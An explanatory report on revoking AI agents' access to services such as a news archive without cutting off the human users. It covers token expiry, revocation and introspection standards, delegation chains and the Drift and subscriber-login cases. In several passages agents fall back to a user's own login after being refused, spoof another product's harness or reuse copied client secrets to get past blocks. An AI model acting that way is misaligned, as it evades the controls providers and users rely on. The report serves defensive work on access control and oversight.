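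The flags also depend on the device or program that sets them. Browser testing tools include virtual authenticators, programs that can report a present and verified user when nobody is there. A website can ask for an attestation of the authenticator's model when someone registers a passkey, but many passkeys that sync between devices don't come with one. Under the passkey data format, an authenticator built for agents would be able to report that no person was present, but a website that follows the standard sign-in procedure would reject the response. Agents would therefore need a separate sign-in route where the website expects a key that belongs to software.

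Personhood credentials are meant to show that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who it is. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed that an issuer, such as a government, give each person no more than one. The holder could then prove to a website that they have a credential, and would have a different pseudonym on each website. An archive could use this to limit each person to 500 articles a day, even if they opened ten accounts.

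The limit would apply to the reporter and the reporter's agents together, so it would prevent bulk downloading but not show which of them made a request. Adler and colleagues listed verified delegation to AI agents as one use of these credentials, so a valid credential may well accompany a request that an agent chose. People might also lend or sell their credentials.

Even proof that a person was present for every request wouldn't show who chose the search terms. The reporter could ask a chatbot for search terms, type them into the archive by hand and touch a security key each time. The archive would correctly conclude that a person was present and had sent every request, although a model had written all the search terms.

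## Revoking the agent's access and keeping the human's

A provider can stop an agent without knowing who chose each search if it can withdraw something the agent needs and the reporter doesn't. The table lists what the archive could withdraw, from narrowest to broadest.

| What the archive withdraws | Example | What stops | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One access token | `t-58c2` | Requests with that token | Nobody, but the agent may soon have another token |
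| One user's grant to one agent | `reporter-07` with `research-agent` | That agent's work for that reporter, including renewals | Nobody |
| One instance | `sess-9f2c` | One running copy of an agent | Anyone who shares that copy |
| One product for all users | ExampleResearch | Every copy, at every customer | Everyone who uses the product |
| One platform | `agent-cloud` | Every agent on the platform | All the platform's customers |
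| The whole account | `reporter-07` | Everything under that login | The reporter |

Closing one account affects far fewer people than refusing a platform, but it always cuts off the person.

The archive would usually do best to start by revoking the reporter's grant to the agent. Refusing a whole product makes more sense when every copy has the same fault, such as when a release ignores download limits.

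Changing the password may not stop the agent. The FBI warned in *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) that a malicious app can get around password resets once someone has authorized it. The app keeps its access through its own OAuth token, and a legitimate agent has such a token too.

### How a withdrawal takes effect

The simplest way to end the agent's access is to let its token expire and refuse to issue another. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) that delegation tokens last only seconds to minutes.

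The program that holds a token can cancel it early by sending a request to the authorization server, as specified in the IETF's token revocation standard, RFC 7009. This works well when the reporter clicks "disconnect" in the agent's settings, but an agent that is out of control may never send the request. The archive therefore needs its own way to cancel a grant.

An agent often has both an access token and a refresh token. The archive should cancel both, along with the approval they were issued under. Cancelling only the refresh token stops the agent from renewing its access, but the access token it already has may keep working until it expires. If the agent still has its refresh token, it can replace a cancelled access token with a new one.

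An API that checks only the signature and expiry time of an agent's token will accept it until it expires, even if the agent's access has been revoked. To detect the revocation, the API needs to check the token with the authorization server, which RFC 7662 standardises as introspection. It can do this on every request, or reuse each result for a short time to reduce the load. If the authorization server goes down, the API must either reject the agents' requests or accept tokens that may have been revoked.

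The newspaper may also want to stop the agent from its side. The Shared Signals Framework, from the OpenID Foundation, lets organisations send each other security events, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as the end of a session. The newspaper's sign-on system could send the archive an event when an administrator disables the agent. Kasselman and colleagues' proposed framework would then require the archive to stop using any cached decisions and tokens that were no longer valid.

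The newspaper and the archive must set this up in advance and agree on how an event identifies the agent. If the event contains only `reporter-07`, the archive may end the reporter's own session. An event can also fail to arrive, so the tokens should still expire soon.

### How long the agent can continue

If withdrawing an agent's access takes an hour to take effect, an agent that sends two requests a second can send up to 7,200 more. In general, the maximum is the request rate multiplied by the delay.

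| How the provider checks access | Longest delay | Further requests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, valid for one hour | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 |
| Self-contained token, valid for five minutes | 300 seconds | 600 |
| Live check, with answers cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 |

These are upper limits, which apply if the agent got a new token, or the API cached an answer, just before the withdrawal. If the withdrawal came at a random moment in the token's life, the average would be half the upper limit.

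The table also assumes that the authorization server learns of the withdrawal immediately. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest adding the time the news takes to arrive:

*N* = *r* × (*T* + *d*)

Here *r* is the request rate, *T* is the token's lifetime and *d* is the time the newspaper's message takes to reach the archive. If *d* is one minute, the server might issue one more five-minute token just before the message arrives. The agent could then send 2 × (300 + 60) = 720 further requests.

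Carleton gives a similar limit for the Workload Authorization Grant, in which an agent exchanges a statement signed by its platform for an access token. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. The agent can still use any statement it already has, so its access can continue for up to the remaining life of that statement plus the life of an access token. The example statement in the draft lasts 300 seconds. With a one-hour access token, the agent could therefore continue for up to 3,900 seconds and send 7,800 requests, compared with 1,200 requests with a five-minute token.

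Carleton's draft forbids refresh tokens, which would extend the delay. But it does not yet include a signal to tell the archive's authorization server that the platform has permanently retired an agent. If the archive itself decides to refuse the agent, it can reject new statements immediately and wait only for existing access tokens to expire. To avoid that wait, it could have its API refuse the agent by name.

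The time it takes to decide to revoke an agent's access can matter more than the time it takes for the token to stop working. If the wire service takes twenty minutes to notice the downloads and find the right person to call, the agent sends 2,400 requests before anyone revokes its access. A daily cap also limits the damage during that time.

### When the agent keeps going

After the archive refuses the agent's token, the agent may try the reporter's own credential. A subscriber described a similar case in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a post on Google's developer forum. OpenClaw, an agent program from outside Google, had fallen back to the subscriber's login for Antigravity, Google's AI coding product. The subscriber noticed only after the agent had used the login.

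The best remedy is to keep the reporter's credentials where the agent can't reach them, such as in a broker or under a separate account on the laptop. If the agent already has the newsroom's key, the wire service has to replace it. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's guide, an old credential can keep working for a short grace period after it is replaced, which would give twelve reporters time to switch. The agent could also use the old key during that period, so the wire service should put a low cap on it until it stops working.

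The provider can also check its logs for requests that continue where it refused the agent. If it refuses the agent at page 212 and the newsroom key requests page 213 ten seconds later, the agent has very probably switched keys. This is better evidence than query patterns alone, because the provider knows when it refused the agent and what the agent would have requested next. This check won't help if the agent waits until the next day or rewrites the search.

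The planning reporter might also approve the agent again, perhaps without knowing why it stopped. The archive can prevent this by blocking that agent for that reporter until an administrator at the newspaper lifts the block. The reporter could still connect a different agent and give it the same instructions.

A clear notice would prevent some repeat offences. In *Appeal*, another thread on Google's forum, a subscriber blamed a suspension on OpenClaw, which they had already removed, and got access back in three days. Google then suspended them again, and this time they blamed an extension that automatically sent messages to trigger early quota resets. A notice with the program's name, if known, and the times of some of its requests would have made the cause easier to find.

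*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. If the agent asked the archive to prepare a bulk export, the archive must cancel that job separately or the file may still arrive.

Revoking the agent's access doesn't remove the stories it has already downloaded from wherever it put them. The archive can use its logs to send the newspaper a list of those stories, and its contract can require the newspaper to delete the copies. But the archive would have to trust the newspaper's word that it had done so, and the agent may have passed the text to other companies' systems.

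Sub-agents' access is harder to revoke because they may have their own tokens. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a delegation also invalidate every delegation that came from it. This works well if each sub-agent takes work from only one agent, but it can interrupt other people's work if agents share a sub-agent.

### Revoking one link among many

Suppose the planning reporter's agent and the courts reporter's agent both send work to a shared agent that reads archive articles. The reading agent sends long articles to a summarising agent. The newspaper then withdraws the planning agent's permission to use the reading agent.

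If the newspaper's software cuts off everything downstream of that link, both shared agents stop and the courts reporter loses them too. Liu and colleagues propose revoking access only from agents that have no other valid path to it. They treat the delegations as a network *G* and the withdrawn link as *e*. The agents that should lose access are

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

where reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have an unbroken chain of permission from a trusted starting point. The backslash means "except those in". In this example, both shared agents still have a path through the courts reporter's agent, so neither loses access.

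When the newspaper withdraws several links together, its software has to work out their combined effect. If the newspaper withdraws both agents' links to the reading agent, the reading and summarising agents should stop. But if the software works out each withdrawal separately from the original network, it finds an alternative path each time and stops neither. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random networks and found that in about 21% of them, this method left running at least one agent that should have stopped.

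A company that can revoke access only in its own systems may also leave agents running elsewhere. If another company hosts the summarising agent, the newspaper's software may stop the reading agent but not the summarising one.

To test these methods with agent software, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and repeated each 20 times. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single link. Cutting off everything downstream gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and revoking only within one organisation did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, but its own rule defines the right answer. The workflows were also controlled examples, so the percentages don't show how often these errors happen in real newsrooms.

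An archive could check a VERA revocation from signed records without asking a central service. In a network of 2,000 agents, it took about 2 milliseconds to work out who should lose access and 464 milliseconds to verify the proof. The archive would do this once for each revocation, not for each search. VERA doesn't cover how the revocation reaches the archive, so it can still arrive late.

The rule also assumes that any one valid permission is enough, so an archive that required approval from both reporters would need a different rule. Even where one permission is enough, the reading agent might still have some of the planning reporter's searches in its queue. The archive should refuse any request whose token lists the planning agent anywhere in the chain, and keep serving the courts reporter's requests.

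### Drift at Salesforce

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot made by Salesloft, to copy data from Salesforce customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. According to the FBI, this ended the attackers' access through Drift.

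Salesforce later extended the block beyond Drift's tokens. Its *Security Advisories* record that it had disabled Drift's connection by 27 August, and all connections to products from Salesloft, Drift's supplier, by 28 August.

Salesforce cut off Drift but not the customers' accounts. In its notices, Salesforce mentioned only the connections, so people could presumably still sign in as usual. But every company that used Drift lost its connection, whether or not the attackers had taken its data. According to Jones, administrators had to reauthorize their connections after the tokens were revoked.

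Revoking the Salesforce tokens didn't end Drift's access to other services. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens separately. The affected companies themselves had to find and replace any passwords and keys to other systems that were in the stolen Salesforce data.

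The attackers' User-Agent strings included `python-requests/2.32.4`, which is almost identical to the one the planning reporter's agent sends. Blocking that string could have stopped many harmless scripts, whereas revoking Drift's tokens did not affect them.

### Outside agents on subscribers' logins

In early 2026, Anthropic and Google blocked outside agent programs that used people's subscriptions. This case is closer to the newspaper's problem because the subscribers had connected the programs themselves.

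Anthropic blocked outside programs that had been presenting themselves as its coding agent, Claude Code, to use a subscriber's login. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness" (the software around the model), VentureBeat reported. AI CERTs, a training company, quotes the resulting error message as "This credential is only authorized for use with Claude Code." This suggests that the subscriber could still use the same login in Claude Code.

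VentureBeat also reports that some users lost their accounts as well as the tool, because abuse filters automatically banned them by mistake. The blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that in February Anthropic changed its consumer terms to limit subscribers' OAuth tokens to Claude Code and Claude.ai. Other programs needed API keys, which Anthropic charged for by use.

Google's block that month was broader. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, wrote that heavy use had degraded the service and that Google had to "quickly shut off access to these users", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). PiunikaWeb later reported that Google had blocked accounts where most of the activity came from software other than Antigravity, in many cases over 90% of it.

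Mohan said that the affected users had lost only Antigravity and could still use Gmail, YouTube and other Google services. Some users disputed this, and one posted an email from Google about a disabled Google account. The email cited a policy violation but didn't mention OpenClaw, so it is unclear whether the account was disabled in connection with OpenClaw. Others said they had also lost Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool.

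Other evidence supports Mohan's account. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a suspended subscriber said that the Gemini web app still worked. A later thread, *Account suspended (403 ToS) on Antigravity + Gemini CLI*, included the error message "This service has been disabled in this account". So Google usually seems to have left most of each account working. But it cut off both people and their agents from Antigravity, including at least one person who used it every day.

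Google may have had no easy way to block only OpenClaw. A user in *Account Restricted Without WARNING* said that OpenClaw used a client identifier and secret copied from Gemini CLI, Google's own program, whose source code is public. If so, refusing that identifier would have blocked Gemini CLI too. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic used "client fingerprinting" to tell its own software from imitations.

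On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. It kept the ban on using an Antigravity login with those tools and recommended a separate API key from one of its developer services. If an agent using that key causes trouble, Google can revoke the key without affecting the subscriber's login.

### A revocation drill

The newspaper can test whether this works before it has a real problem. It should agree on a time with the archive, well away from any deadline. The reporter's credentials and signed-in browser should stay where they usually are, because moving them would hide the most likely failure.

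The newspaper makes up a name, such as "Ormsley Tidal Tramway", and tells the test agent to include it in every search. No reporter would search for this name, so the archive can recognise the agent's searches even if they arrive under a reporter's login. The agent also downloads ten real articles and starts two sub-agents, one that works only for it and one that the courts reporter's agent also uses.

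The time limits below assume five-minute tokens and allow one minute for the withdrawal to reach the archive.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The archive picks one of the agent's searches from its log | Within ten minutes, the archive and the newspaper identify the agent and its user | They can identify only the newspaper or the reporter |
| The archive withdraws the reporter's grant to the agent | No search by the agent succeeds after six minutes | Any later search succeeds |
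| The planning reporter and a colleague search by hand every minute | Every search works, with no extra sign-in | The archive refuses either person or makes them sign in again |
| The newspaper restarts the agent and tells it to finish the task | The invented name appears under no other credential | It appears under a reporter's login or another key |
| The planning reporter clicks "allow" again | The archive refuses until an administrator approves | The agent gets a new token |
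| Both sub-agents keep trying to search | The test agent's own sub-agent stops within six minutes, and the shared one keeps working for the courts reporter | The test agent's own sub-agent continues, or the courts reporter's work stops |
| The newspaper looks for the ten downloaded articles | It finds and deletes every copy it knows the agent made | It can't account for an article in the archive's log |

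The drill fails if the agent stops but either person loses access, because the archive could stop the agent just by closing the reporter's account. Both people should keep searching by hand during all the other tests, because a later step, such as replacing a key, may interrupt one of them.

If the agent falls back to a reporter's login, the newspaper should move that credential out of the agent's reach and run the whole drill again. It should also repeat the drill when it changes the agent's software, because an update could add a new fallback.

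The newspaper can run a similar drill with the wire service, but if the agent and the human share one key, the drill would fail as soon as the service revoked it. The newspaper could cite that failure when asking the service for a second key.
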